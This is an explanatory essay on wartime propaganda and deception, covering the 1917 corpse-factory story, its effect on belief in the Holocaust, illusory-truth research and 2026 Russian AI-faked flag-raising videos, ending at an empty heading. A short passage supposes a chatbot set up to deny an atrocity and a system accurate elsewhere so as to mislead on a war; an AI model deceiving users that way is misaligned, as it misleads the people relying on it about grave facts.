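# Truthfulness and deception in wartime information: propaganda, AI persuasion and the problem of trust

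## What does "truth is the first casualty of war" mean, and which terms does the question need?

Countries at war fight over what people believe as well as over territory. Governments want recruits, allies and a discouraged enemy, and these are easier to get if certain people believe certain things, true or not. Most of their audience knows this. An adversarial information environment is a setting like this one, in which some speakers gain by misleading their audience and the audience knows it. In the 2020s, AI systems that write text, make pictures and answer questions about the news have become part of this environment, both as tools of the warring parties and as sources that ordinary people consult. The usual summary of the subject, "truth is the first casualty of war", is much older than these systems.

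### Where the saying comes from

Nobody knows who coined the phrase "truth is the first casualty of war". The English writer Samuel Johnson expressed the idea in different words on 11 November 1758, during the Seven Years' War, in an essay about journalists for his series *The Idler*. The essay, collected in *The Works of Samuel Johnson, LL.D. in Nine Volumes, Volume 04*, lists "the diminution of the love of truth" among the calamities of war. In *Truth is the first casualty*, the quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2011) found two other similar lines. An 1836 reprint of Anne Grant's memoirs calls truth "the first victim to fear and policy", and a religious periodical of April 1904 printed a joke about truth taking slow trains in wartime.

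The familiar wording appears in July 1915, when Ethel Snowden, a British peace campaigner, told a meeting in San Diego that "someone" had called truth the first casualty of warfare. O'Toole (2023), in *Quote*, credited a fellow researcher, Jonathan Lighter, with finding the newspaper report. Her husband Philip Snowden, a Labour member of parliament, used the line the next year in his introduction to Morel's *Truth and the War* (1916), attributing it only with "it has been said". Arthur Ponsonby, a British politician, put it at the front of *Falsehood in War-Time* (1928), his collection of First World War lies, in quotation marks but without naming a source.

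Many books attribute the line to a speech that Hiram Johnson, a US senator, gave in 1917 or 1918, but no one has found that speech. O'Toole (2020), in *Quote*, found a *Baltimore Sun* report of 16 January 1929 in which Johnson uses the line while discussing the Kellogg–Briand Pact, a treaty renouncing war. A 1948 dictionary of proverbs moved the date back to 1918, for reasons O'Toole could not determine. According to NYU Journalism's description, Phillip Knightley's history of war reporting, *The First Casualty*, opens with Johnson saying the line in 1917. The line is also attributed, without support, to the Greek playwright Aeschylus, and O'Toole traced that attribution as far back as a notebook that John F. Kennedy kept around 1945.

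The people who spread the line between 1915 and 1928 had a political cause. According to the biographical note in the German edition of his book, *Lügen in Kriegszeiten* (2022), Ponsonby was a pacifist who in 1914 helped found the Union of Democratic Control, which pressed for a more accountable foreign policy. Morel was the group's secretary. They may well have been right about their governments, but they should be read as participants in a domestic dispute about the war.

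### Three claims in one sentence

The saying packs together at least three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The most obvious meaning is that governments lie more once a war begins. Ponsonby argued that a government that needs recruits and public stamina has to present its own side as blameless and the enemy as criminal, so it "cannot afford" to tell the truth. He thought the need was greatest in countries without conscription, where men have to be persuaded to enlist. This argument about incentives is good, but his comparison between periods is weaker. He wrote that there "must have been" more deliberate lying from 1914 to 1918 than in any other period, but this was an inference, as he had collected wartime examples and had no peacetime count to compare them with. He also conceded that officials sometimes did not know the truth themselves.

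The saying can also mean that audiences lose the means of checking what they are told, which can happen without anyone lying. This is what Philip Snowden mostly had in mind. His introduction moves directly from the saying to governments suppressing criticism, "however honest and true", that might cast doubt on their country's position. William Trufant Foster, president of Reed College in Oregon, made the same complaint in March 1917, weeks before the United States entered the war. In a lecture that Popik excerpts from the local press in *The first casualty of war is truth*, Foster pointed to the censorship in force in every warring country. *Guerre, information et propagande, France 1914-1918*, a French survey article, finds that censorship and the difficulty of moving news made information suspect even when it was accurate.

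In Samuel Johnson's version, people come to care less about truth. This is the hardest of the three versions to test, and the account of one of the best witnesses complicates it. Marc Bloch, a French historian of the Middle Ages who served in the First World War, published an essay on the war's false reports in 1921. In a passage that APHG's *Son travail sur les fausses nouvelles* (2026) reprints for schools, he recalled a superior telling him, in the last days of the 1914 retreat, that the Russians were bombarding Berlin. Bloch dimly felt that this was absurd, but he was worn out and the idea was too pleasant to reject. He still valued truth but was too tired to act on it, which to an observer would look much like caring less about it.

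The distinction matters in practice because candid officials would reduce lying and a free press would make claims easier to check, but neither does much for an exhausted reader who badly wants good news.

### Being wrong, lying and deceiving

Bloch also saw a small rumour start. In September 1917 his regiment held a sector of the Chemin des Dames, north of the little town of Braisne; the Province de Liège's *Le témoignage des combattants de la Première Guerre mondiale* reprints his account of the setting. The French had captured a German soldier from Bremen, which is "Brème" in French. Men who had never heard of Bremen heard "Braisne", and concluded that the prisoner had kept a shop there before the war and must be a spy. According to Bloch, the soldiers replaced a meaningless sound with a familiar one, at a time when everyone was already looking for traitors. Farella (2026) sets this explanation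 as a classroom exercise in *Marc Bloch dans la Grande Guerre*.

A soldier who passed this story on was honest but not truthful. Honesty means saying what one believes and not trying to create false beliefs, while truthfulness means saying what is true. (Philosophers often use "truthful" to mean honest, which causes confusion.) The story was misinformation, which is false content from people who do not know it is false. If an officer who knew about Bremen had repeated it to keep the sentries alert, it would have been disinformation, which is false or misleading content from someone who knows that it is. The two differ only in what the speaker knows, which outsiders can rarely tell.

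Lying is narrower. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by making a statement they believe is false to someone else, intending that person to believe it is true. The statement need not be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, set in the Spanish Civil War, a prisoner sends his interrogators to a cemetery to look for a comrade who he thinks is hiding somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, so the prisoner lied even though his statement was true. Conversely, a leader who sincerely believes the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and announces it, has not lied if there turn out to be none.

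Deception means intentionally causing a false belief, so a liar whom nobody believes has not deceived anyone. It doesn't require a false statement. Suppose an army loses 900 soldiers on Monday and 40 on Tuesday, and its spokesman releases only Tuesday's figure so that people at home will think few soldiers are dying in the offensive. The figure is correct, so he hasn't lied, but if the public draws the conclusion he wanted, he has deceived them. Philosophers call this paltering.

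Silence can also deceive. During the Falklands War of 1982, Sir Frank Cooper, the senior civil servant at Britain's Ministry of Defence, did not always deny untrue reports that helped Britain, according to MercoPress (2002), a news agency covering the South Atlantic. His silence was not a lie on the traditional definition, because a lie requires a statement. It was deception if he kept quiet in order to keep the Argentines in error, and his critics accused him of misleading the press for that purpose.

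A true statement can deceive a listener who distrusts the speaker, and enemies in a war are constantly in this position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an old joke about two travellers on a train from Moscow. Pavel says, correctly, that he is going to Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar for saying Pinsk only to make Trofim think he was going to Minsk. If Trofim had been slightly less clever, his distrust would have led him to conclude from Pavel's true statement that Pavel was going to Minsk.

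People also tell falsehoods that they don't expect anyone to believe. In one example from the philosophical literature, a doctor in an Iraqi hospital during the Iraq war tells a journalist "I see no uniforms" while patients in uniform are in plain view. The philosopher Roy Sorensen counts this as a lie because he defines lying as asserting what one does not believe. The traditional definition also requires an intent to deceive, so it excludes this case, since the doctor had no hope of fooling anyone. The dispute is unresolved, but such statements are not deception on either view.

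Propaganda, the broadest of these terms, is communication organised to move an audience toward the sender's ends, whether its content is true or false. Britain's propaganda department at Crewe House dropped millions of leaflets on the German army and, according to a later book about its work, used only "truthful statements". Ponsonby did not believe this, since the same book described faked letters and bogus book covers. But the leaflets would have been propaganda even if the claim had been accurate, so a reader cannot tell from that word alone whether they were true.

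### Language models and synthetic media

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Every chatbot is built on one. The initial training text, called a corpus, includes much of the public web along with books and other writing. The model predicts the next fragment of a passage, compares its prediction with the actual text, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to do better. Over trillions of fragments it learns grammar and many facts, along with errors and slogans that recur in the text. This stage of training favours matching what people wrote, whether or not it is true. If nearly everything written about the shelling of a village comes from one army's press office, the model is most likely to produce that army's version.

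Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers give it examples of good answers, have people or other models score its replies, and adjust it to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers can also use this stage to decide how a chatbot handles a disputed massacre or a contested border, and when it declines to answer. Many chatbots also search the web as they reply, so whatever is online that day can affect their answers.

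The word "honest" is awkward for such a system because honesty refers to belief, and researchers disagree about whether a model has beliefs. Tests of AI honesty therefore need a workable substitute for belief. A person can still lie to other people through a machine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, for instance by typing false answers into a bank's cash machine. An official who sets up a chatbot to deny an atrocity that he knows took place is lying to its users, whether or not the chatbot has beliefs.

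Synthetic media are images, audio or video made or altered by AI, and a deepfake is synthetic media that imitates a real person or event. Faked photographs predate AI, and Ponsonby devoted a chapter to them. A genuine photograph captioned with the wrong date can also deceive without AI. AI has mainly made convincing fakes easier to make, which changes how much a genuine picture can prove.

### What a piece of evidence is worth

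The likelihood ratio makes this exact. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false)

Multiplying the odds on the claim before the evidence arrived by the ratio gives the odds after it. Suppose there is a rumour that a bridge was blown up last night, and past experience with such rumours suggests a 20% chance that it is right, or odds of 1 to 4. Then a video of the wrecked bridge appears. If the bridge fell, the chance of seeing a video like this is perhaps 60%. If it did not, someone would have had to fake one, and the chance of that is perhaps 6%. The ratio is 10, so the odds become 10 to 4, and the probability rises to about 71%.

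If fakes become so easy to make that a video like this would turn up 30% of the time even with the bridge intact, the ratio drops to 2 and the probability reaches only 33%. Even if the video is the same genuine recording in both cases, it is now much weaker evidence because other people could have faked one like it.

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is worthless, since it was equally likely either way. In 1758 Johnson complained that wartime news-writers report a battle in which "we and our friends, whether conquering or conquered, did all". Such an account reads the same after a victory as after a defeat, so readers can't use it to tell which happened. An army's admission of its own heavy losses is usually stronger evidence, because an army would seldom admit to losses it had not suffered.

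### Trusting content and trusting a system

Someone who watches the bridge video can decide whether to believe it by asking who filmed it and whether the shadows and the river match the place. If they ask a chatbot whether the video is genuine, they have to decide whether to trust the chatbot, and that takes a different kind of evidence. To judge a system that supplies or assesses such material, they need to know how it behaves over many thousands of answers, including the ones nobody will check, and what its maker wanted from it.

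An AI system's good record on ordinary subjects is only modest reassurance about its answers on a war, because a system built to mislead people about one war would be most effective if it were accurate about everything else. Asking the system whether it is honest does not help, because honest and deceptive systems would both say yes (a likelihood ratio of about 1). The two problems are also connected, because people turn to AI systems to judge content they cannot judge themselves, but checking a system's answers about a war requires facts established without relying on that system.

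## What does lying in wartime do to belief, at the time and afterwards?

In April 1917 British newspapers reported that the Germans were boiling down their own dead soldiers for fat. The report was false, but millions of people believed it. In 1943 the chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee was still citing it as a reason to doubt news from occupied Poland.

### How the corpse factory story spread

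By 1915, when the naval blockade had left Germany short of fat, people in Britain were gossiping that Germans made glycerine, an ingredient of explosives, from corpses. *The German Corpse Factory* (Neander, 2013) traces how the gossip became news. Early in 1917 a version appeared in newspapers in China, which Britain wanted in the war. In March the Belgian exile press described a factory near the Belgian border. Then a German war correspondent mentioned passing a *Kadaververwertungsanstalt*, a plant for processing carcasses. *Kadaver* normally means a dead animal, and the German army did run such plants.

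On 17 April *The Times* and the *Daily Mail*, both owned by Lord Northcliffe, printed the Belgian account together with the German correspondent's sentence, translating *Kadaver* as "corpse". The German sentence looked like an admission that the horrifying Belgian account was true. Reuters, a news agency whose general manager held an unpaid post in British propaganda, sent the story round the world the same day. The minister Lord Robert Cecil made the story more believable by asserting almost nothing. When a member of parliament asked about it, he replied that he had only the newspapers to go on, but that the charge was not incredible given what else the German army had done.

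Historians disagree about who was misleading whom. Adrian Gregory argues that most false atrocity stories began with soldiers and civilians, so that "the public were misleading the press". Neander describes a feedback loop, in which print made a rumour respectable, readers retold it and wrote to the papers, and editors decided whether to keep it going. Neander's account fits the timing of the corpse factory rumour better, since the rumour was about two years old when *The Times* printed it and became world news within days. But if Gregory is even partly right, a government that never lied would still have had to deal with the corpse factory story.

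Belief in a false story also led some people to say they had witnessed it. After Allied troops captured the St Quentin canal tunnel in 1918, soldiers said they had found a corpse factory inside. It was a German cookhouse that a shell had hit. An Australian general, Talbot Hobbs, investigated and found the report groundless, yet in 1925 veterans were still writing to newspapers to say they had seen the factory themselves. The journalist C. E. Montague visited the tunnel during the war, and an Australian sergeant, visibly disappointed by how ordinary it was, told him, "Can't believe a word you read, sir, can you?" In his memoir *Disenchantment* (1922), Montague also recalls a censor who cut the word "good" from a correspondent's phrase "good German cigars".

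### How it came apart

In October 1925 John Charteris, who had headed intelligence for the British army in France, spoke at a dinner in New York. According to the *New York Times*, he said he had started the story by switching the labels on captured photographs. He denied this when he got home, and historians now mostly doubt that he invented the rumour, which was already circulating. But Britain had just negotiated a treaty with Germany at Locarno, and the opposition in Parliament kept raising the matter.

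On 2 December the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told the House of Commons that the German chancellor had authorised him to say the corpse factory story never had any foundation, and that he accepted this. According to the cable printed in New Zealand in the Evening Star's *Corpse Factory* (1925), he also hoped that nobody would revive the story, but he did not say who had spread it. The statement was therefore less than the formal apology Neander calls it. Newspapers still took it as a confession, and one in Richmond, Virginia, wrote of "wholesale lying on the part of trusted Governments".

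Ponsonby gave the story a chapter in *Falsehood in War-Time*, which made it the standard example of a propaganda lie. But he went too far in debunking atrocity reports. He reprinted a series of cuttings as proof that newspapers manufacture atrocities. In them, a harmless item about church bells and the fall of Antwerp grows, paper by paper, into a horror story. The series was a German satire on Allied propaganda. He also dismissed the Belgian testimony about the invasion of 1914, relying partly on American correspondents who had toured Belgium as guests of the German General Staff. German troops had in fact killed about 6,500 civilians in Belgium and France that year, according to Horne and Kramer's *German Atrocities, 1914* (2001).

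Wallis (2010), in *The Vagaries of British Compassion*, concludes that within ten years of the armistice "real German atrocities became a myth" to the British. The exposure of propaganda was only part of the reason. In 1920 British forces in Ireland were burning property and killing civilians in reprisal, and critics at home compared them to the Germans in Belgium, which made it awkward to keep denouncing the Germans.

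### What a liar's reputation costs a true report

After wartime lies, it was reasonable for a reader to distrust the next atrocity report, which makes the damage to trust hard to undo. Suppose that before seeing the report, the reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the massacre happened, or odds of 1 to 9. A careful source would carry the report 90% of the time if the massacre happened and 10% if it did not, a likelihood ratio of 9. A report from that source would therefore raise the odds to 9 to 9, or 50%.

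Suppose the source is known to carry such reports 60% of the time even when nothing has happened. The ratio drops to 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, and the odds become 1.5 to 9, a probability of about 14%. The reader ends at 14% even if the massacre is real and the report is entirely accurate.

| What the reader sees | Combined ratio | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One careful source | 9 | 50% |
| One source that reports almost regardless | 1.5 | 14% |
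| Ten outlets copying the careful source | 9 | 50% |
| Two careful sources, independent of each other | 81 | 90% |
| Six careless sources, independent of each other | about 11 | 56% |

Ten outlets that copy one source count as one report, because if the original is wrong, all ten are wrong. An outlet that checks the story before printing it adds as much evidence as its check provides. If one report multiplies the odds that a story is true by 9, a reader who mistakes ten copies for independent reports multiplies the odds by 9 ten times and ends up practically certain. In 1917, newspaper readers from Singapore to Wellington could find the corpse factory story in one paper after another, but most of those papers were drawing on the same few paragraphs.

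The last row shows how the liar affects other witnesses. One careful witness used to be enough to bring a reader to even odds. Once readers class all witnesses to atrocities as careless, it takes six independent witnesses.

### Did the exposure delay belief in the Holocaust?

On 2 September 1942 a telegram from Recha Sternbuch, a relief worker in Switzerland, reached the Polish embassy in Washington. It said that the Germans had murdered about a hundred thousand Jews in Warsaw and were making soap and fertiliser from the bodies. The murders were real, but serious historians of the Holocaust reject the soap factories as a legend. The telegram therefore combined true news with the detail most likely to get it dismissed.

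Neander collects the reactions. That same month the American consul in Geneva wrote that such reports included stories "obviously left over from the horror tales of the last war". In August 1943 they reminded Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, of the corpse story, which he called "a grotesque lie". In September 1944, after the Soviet army had captured the Majdanek camp, the American magazine *The Christian Century* found the parallel "too striking to be overlooked". The historian Walter Laqueur, who studied what the Allies knew, remarked, "No one wanted to be misled for the second time within one generation." Neander has "no doubt" that the soap detail undermined the reports and delayed action that might have saved many lives.

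These documents prove that officials and editors remembered the corpse factory and used it as a reason for doubt, but they can't show what the same people would have believed without it. Lord Halifax, the British ambassador in Washington, also thought of the earlier story when he saw the Sternbuch telegram, but judged the new one "a good deal more likely to be true". Other readers judged the reports of murder separately from the claim about soap. One member of the American Jewish Congress doubted only the soap, and the French economist Étienne Mantoux suspected that the Nazis had planted that claim so that people would disbelieve the rest.

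Cavendish-Bentinck had other grounds for doubt. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Great Britian & the Holocaust*, he did not find the reports credible, although the Polish courier Jan Karski had brought an account out of Poland in November 1942. In his minute, he also complained that Poles, and Jews even more, exaggerated German atrocities to stir up the British. The corpse factory story isn't needed to explain this prejudice about the witnesses. A State Department telegram of 30 August 1943 records that the Allies cut a mention of gas chambers from a declaration on German crimes in Poland because the British thought the evidence insufficient.

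Wallis makes the best case against the argument. In the 1930s, after the exposure of 1925, the British public believed reports of atrocities in Abyssinia, Spain and China and responded with great sympathy. A general disbelief in atrocity stories should have blunted those responses too. Wallis concludes that the British understood what was happening to the Jews but cared less about it, in what he calls a "hierarchy of compassion". The timing partly supports him. In December 1942 the Allied governments publicly declared that Germany was exterminating the Jews, and more than two hundred members of parliament then signed a motion supporting immediate measures, but little came of it. Disbelief doesn't explain well why governments failed to act on facts they had announced themselves. The Jewish Chronicle gives other motives, including the Foreign Office's worry that attention to Jewish suffering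 would cause trouble in Palestine.

One weakness in the comparison with the 1930s, though, is that reporters could walk through the ruins of Guernica, the Basque town bombed in 1937, but not through Treblinka. A source's bad reputation matters most when nobody can check what it says. Wallis also concedes part of the point by listing Britain's false memory of 1914 as one of three influences on how it received each new report about the Germans.

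Opinion polls suggest that disbelief about the scale of the killings lasted longest. Gallup (1944), in *Three out of every four Americans think mass murder stories by Germans*, reported that most Americans accepted that the killings were happening but underestimated the number of victims. Fewer than a quarter of those who answered put the number above one million, as Gallup later noted, when the Germans and their collaborators had already murdered well over five million Jews. People may have discounted the figure as they would any wartime figure, or they may have found it hard to believe because it was without precedent. No poll can separate the two explanations.

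On this evidence, the corpse factory story probably made some officials and editors slower to respond to reports of the extermination of Jews, chiefly in the months before the Allied declaration of December 1942. It explains much less of the later failure to rescue them.

### Why forewarned people still believe lies

Unlike the reader in the calculation, real readers are bad at remembering who said what and adjusting for it. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977), Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked students to rate how sure they were that each of 60 plausible statements was true, in three sessions two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session. Ratings of the repeated statements rose from about 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, whether they were true or false, while ratings of new ones did not rise. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.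 The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

Knowing the facts only partly protects people from believing false claims that are repeated to them. Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, found that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted things the participants knew, such as the claim that a sari is the skirt worn by Scots. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) found the same effect when participants had seen a false news headline only once before, even if it was labelled as disputed by fact-checkers. The effect is modest, at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations in a meta-analysis of 51 studies by Dechêne and colleagues (2010), so it would matter most for claims that people were already unsure of. Most of the experiments used trivia that participants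 had no reason to care about.

People may also forget the source of a claim sooner than the claim itself. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave American students articles on topics such as atomic submarines, attributing them either to a trusted source such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to a distrusted one such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Immediately afterwards, net opinion had moved 23% towards the trusted sources and only 7% towards the distrusted ones. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. Later researchers found this "sleeper effect" only under fairly narrow conditions, for instance when people learn the source after reading the message. This order is common in war, when corrections follow the news.

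People can't make up for this by spotting liars either. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 studies in which more than 24,000 people judged whether speakers were lying, without special aids or training. They were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They correctly identified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, so they took 53% of the lies for truths. For such a listener, the impression that a speaker is honest has a likelihood ratio of 61 ÷ 53, or about 1.15, which would raise a 10% belief that the speaker is telling the truth to 11%.

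Truth-default theory, which Timothy Levine set out in 2014, describes this lean towards believing. It holds that people assume others are honest unless something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie. This works well in ordinary life because most statements are honest and a small number of people tell most of the lies. On the figures above, someone who hears nine truths for every lie will judge about 60% of statements correctly. If four statements in five are lies, the habit becomes a liability and accuracy falls to about 50%.

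Wartime gives audiences a reason to be suspicious, but they apply their suspicion unevenly. British readers in 1917 distrusted everything German and still believed *The Times*. Greater suspicion would not have been enough, because suspicious listeners mostly reject more truths along with more lies. When Park, Levine and colleagues (2002) asked students how they had found out about a lie, only about 2% had relied solely on how the liar behaved at the time. The rest had used other people's information, physical evidence or a later confession. Such a study leaves out lies that nobody discovered. Similar evidence discredited the corpse factory story, through an inspection of the tunnel and a general's indiscreet remarks at dinner.

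### Installing a belief, or wearing belief out

The corpse factory campaign was meant to convince people that Germans were inhuman, and it depended on their trust in newspapers. Propaganda can also aim to leave people unable to believe anyone, so that the accused side's guilt seems to be one opinion among many. Stories told for that purpose do not have to be credible or even consistent with earlier ones.

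Christopher Paul and Miriam Matthews described Russian propaganda in similar terms in *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model* (2016). They wrote it for RAND, an American research organisation that gets much of its money from the US government, which was by then imposing sanctions on Russia. They list four features: many channels at high volume; speed and constant repetition; no commitment to objective reality; and no commitment to consistency. The first three were not new. The Northcliffe papers carried the corpse factory story almost daily for six weeks, and Reuters supplied the other channels. The unusual feature is the indifference to consistency, which the standard advice on persuasion treats as a mistake.

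Paul and Matthews use laboratory research on repetition, first impressions and multiple sources to argue that the propaganda method works, but they do not measure its effect on any audience. The "might" in their subtitle, "Why It Might Work", is therefore accurate. The finding that repetition increases belief in a statement is evidence that propaganda can instil beliefs, but it doesn't show that contradictory stories erode belief.

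The destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014 lets us compare the two aims. Russian officials and state media offered incompatible accounts, some saying that a Ukrainian fighter jet had shot the plane down and others that a Ukrainian missile had. (A Dutch court found in 2022 that the missile that hit it came from territory held by Russian-backed separatists.) In a poll that month by the Levada Centre, an independent Russian pollster, 46% blamed a Ukrainian missile, 36% a Ukrainian aircraft and 3% the separatists. Respondents mostly agreed that Ukraine was responsible, which was the one thing the stories had in common, although they disagreed about the weapon. This suggests that Russians had not given up on knowing what happened. Some respondents may have given the answer that seemed safe, so the figures need some caution.

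Field evidence from Ukraine also suggests that propaganda persuades some people but not others. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) compared Ukrainian districts near the border where terrain and distance determined whether people could receive Russian television. Reception raised the vote for pro-Russian parties in 2014, mainly where people already leaned that way, and it seems to have put off those who leaned the other way.

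The best evidence that people can become less willing to believe what they are told comes from efforts to counter misinformation. Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks and media-literacy lessons in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, and found that they made people less inclined to believe both false and true claims. Talk of lying can evidently lower trust in general, and a propagandist could exploit that by calling genuine evidence fake, a tactic known as the liar's dividend. It is still a conjecture that a flood of contradictory lies lowers a whole population's trust in the same way.

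### When lying is useful, and who else it deceives

Hardly anyone who writes about war claims that lying is useless in it. The World Socialist Movement's 1930 review *The Great Lie* quotes Ponsonby calling his own book "a demonstration of how lies must be used in war-time". Time's *Ponsonby's Report* reproduces a passage in which Francesco Nitti, Italy's prime minister just after the war, admits that his own side, the Allies, circulated "the most absurd inventions to arouse the fighting spirit of our people". If the cause is just and defeat would be terrible, a lie that keeps an army fighting could prevent more harm than it causes.

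It is hard to tell how well such lies worked. Neander points out that the people who credited Allied propaganda with winning the First World War included the German general Erich Ludendorff, who needed to explain his defeat, and former propagandists who wanted to build their reputations. The evidence that deceiving the enemy worked is stronger. In 1944 the Allies used double agents and dummy equipment to persuade German commanders that the main landing would come at Calais, and the Germans held divisions there for weeks after the Normandy landings. This deception was aimed at a small, hostile audience and only had to last a few months.

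Lies for morale are aimed at the home public, who then judge the war on false information. They may refuse a peace they would otherwise accept, or do things they otherwise wouldn't. For example, newspapers of the time reported that Canadian, Scottish and American troops shot Germans rather than taking them prisoner, after rumours that Germans had crucified Allied soldiers. Lies meant for foreigners also reach the public at home. According to the *New York Times* headline on Charteris's speech, he planted the corpse factory story in a Chinese newspaper, after which it "Got Out of Bounds".

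An army that rewards good news also misleads its own commanders. In Vietnam the United States measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units that reported high counts looked successful, and their counts went up to the people planning the war. When the retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed American generals who had commanded there, about six in ten said the counts were often inflated. False front-line reports have caused the Russian army similar trouble in Ukraine.

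In the Second World War, Joseph Goebbels's propagandists used the corpse factory story, which British newspapers and propagandists had spread in 1917, to tell Germans that British broadcasts were lies. The BBC's German service largely avoided exaggeration and, on Neander's account, became the most trusted source of news in Germany and the occupied countries. Being truthful meant admitting defeats, and a reputation that depends on such admissions is harder for a liar to copy. The corpse factory story also affected the British themselves, because Cavendish-Bentinck weighed the reports from Poland partly against it in 1943.

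## How are the parties to current wars using generated text, images and video?

Russian units in Ukraine often announce that they have captured a village by publishing a video of a soldier holding up a flag there. In 2026 some units, and bloggers who support them, began using AI to add a soldier and a flag to footage of places that Russian troops had not taken. Researchers have documented this more fully than any other use of synthetic media by an army at war, though most of these researchers work in Ukraine or in countries that arm it.

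### Villages captured only on video

The fakes exploit the way outsiders map the war. Mapmakers rely on open-source investigation, which means establishing facts from public material such as videos, satellite images and maps. They match the roofs and roads in a clip to a satellite image to work out where the soldier was standing, and may then mark the place as Russian-held. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, publishes its own maps of the front. According to its *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026), Russian soldiers had been exploiting this method since at least September 2025 by slipping into villages they did not control and filming themselves raising flags there. Those videos were genuine, but they deceived anyone who took a brief visit for control, and AI can produce similar footage without the visit.

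It is unclear when the first AI-generated or AI-altered flag-raising video appeared. In spring 2026 Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, said that Russia had used AI to fabricate a surrender and flag-raising in the village of Piskunivka, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Floods Info Space With AI War Videos as Gains Stall*. The Institute for the Study of War dates the first AI-altered flag video it saw to 11 June. It counted 35 suspected fakes from June to August, of which detection software flagged at least ten with high confidence. The institute thinks the true number is higher, because the software misses alterations that trained analysts can see. However, the rest of the 35 were identified by analysts' judgement, and some of them could be genuine.

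A convincing clip can matter because nobody knows exactly where the front is. Even two groups that don't favour Russia disagreed about which army was advancing in April 2026. Kyiv Post reported that the Ukrainian monitoring group DeepState estimated that Russia had captured 141 square kilometres that month, while an American institute estimated that it had lost 116.

Geolocation can't expose these fakes, because the background usually shows the real village. Analysts have to look at the soldier and the flag instead. In a clip from Bilyi Kolodyaz, in the Kharkiv region, the soldier was improbably large and then vanished. In another, the flag melted into a roof. The makers limit such errors by zooming, panning and cutting quickly between a close-up of a soldier and a wide view of the village. The best-known example, circulated by Russia's Defence Ministry, supposedly showed Russian control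 of Dobropillia, a town in the Donetsk region. Ruslan Leviev, who heads an open-source group called the Conflict Intelligence Team, noticed that the flag suddenly seems to hang from its pole by the opposite edge. He told the Financial Times that video compression could not explain this, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026). These methods catch only fakes with visible faults, so nobody knows how many better ones have gone undetected.

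Detection software linked some of the clips to Sora, made by the American company OpenAI, and Seedance, made by the Chinese company ByteDance. OpenAI closed the Sora app in April 2026 and reportedly planned to withdraw developers' access in September, but the fakes continued. *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026) describes a clip of 15 November about a supposed artillery strike in Druzhkivka. The institute also cited this clip as doctored.

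The Institute for the Study of War sees the fake videos as a largely grassroots effort by several military bloggers and a minority of units. One blogger credited a single brigade with seizing seven settlements more than 10 kilometres beyond the Russian front line. But the institute's report also calls the videos part of a deliberate campaign to make Russian victory look inevitable. Both could be true if units make fakes to please their superiors and the Defence Ministry then finds them useful. The evidence for the first part is better. The ministry's reposts prove that it spread some of the fakes, but not that it ordered them or knew they were fake.

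### Fakes that reach Russian headquarters

The Bilyi Kolodyaz clip appeared on 27 July. Three days later a Russian source claimed that the general in charge of the northern front had dismissed the regiment's commander and one of his battalion commanders because of it. Within about a week Russia's Defence Ministry announced the capture of Bilyi Kolodyaz anyway, while Ukraine's General Staff said the Russians were 10 kilometres away.

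In October, field commanders told President Vladimir Putin that they had taken Dobropillia, and he announced it publicly. Nearly three weeks later, Ukrainian troops were still defending the town, the Financial Times reported. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of the report, one source said that an officer boasts to his colonel, the colonel to a general, and so on up to the General Staff and Putin. By then, the source said, the troops may already be retreating, but the next orders assume they are still in place.

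On 5 December the military analyst Rob Lee said that the Russian command had recently removed the commander of a regiment near Dobropillia for presenting AI-manipulated videos as proof of advances, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War treated the report as unconfirmed and could not tell whether the removal was an isolated case or part of a wider effort against false reporting. If this report and the reports of dismissals in July are both true, the July dismissals did not end the practice.

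Ukrainian officials have an interest in this story, but Russian pro-war bloggers have themselves mocked Russian units for using crude simulations. The bloggers want Russia to win and would have little reason to invent an embarrassment for its army, so their complaints are stronger evidence than another Ukrainian statement would be.

False claims of military advances also serve diplomacy. At a meeting with commanders on 3 July, Putin greatly exaggerated Russian gains in the town of Kostyantynivka, and within two days at least four suspected or confirmed fakes showed flags there. Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said that Putin emphasised the town's capture in a call with President Donald Trump on 4 July. It is not known whether Trump believed him. Meduza, a Russian outlet in exile, reports in *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026) that the Russian and Ukrainian governments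 are both trying to convince Washington that they are winning, and that both have concentrated on Dobropillia.

### Deepfakes that urge surrender

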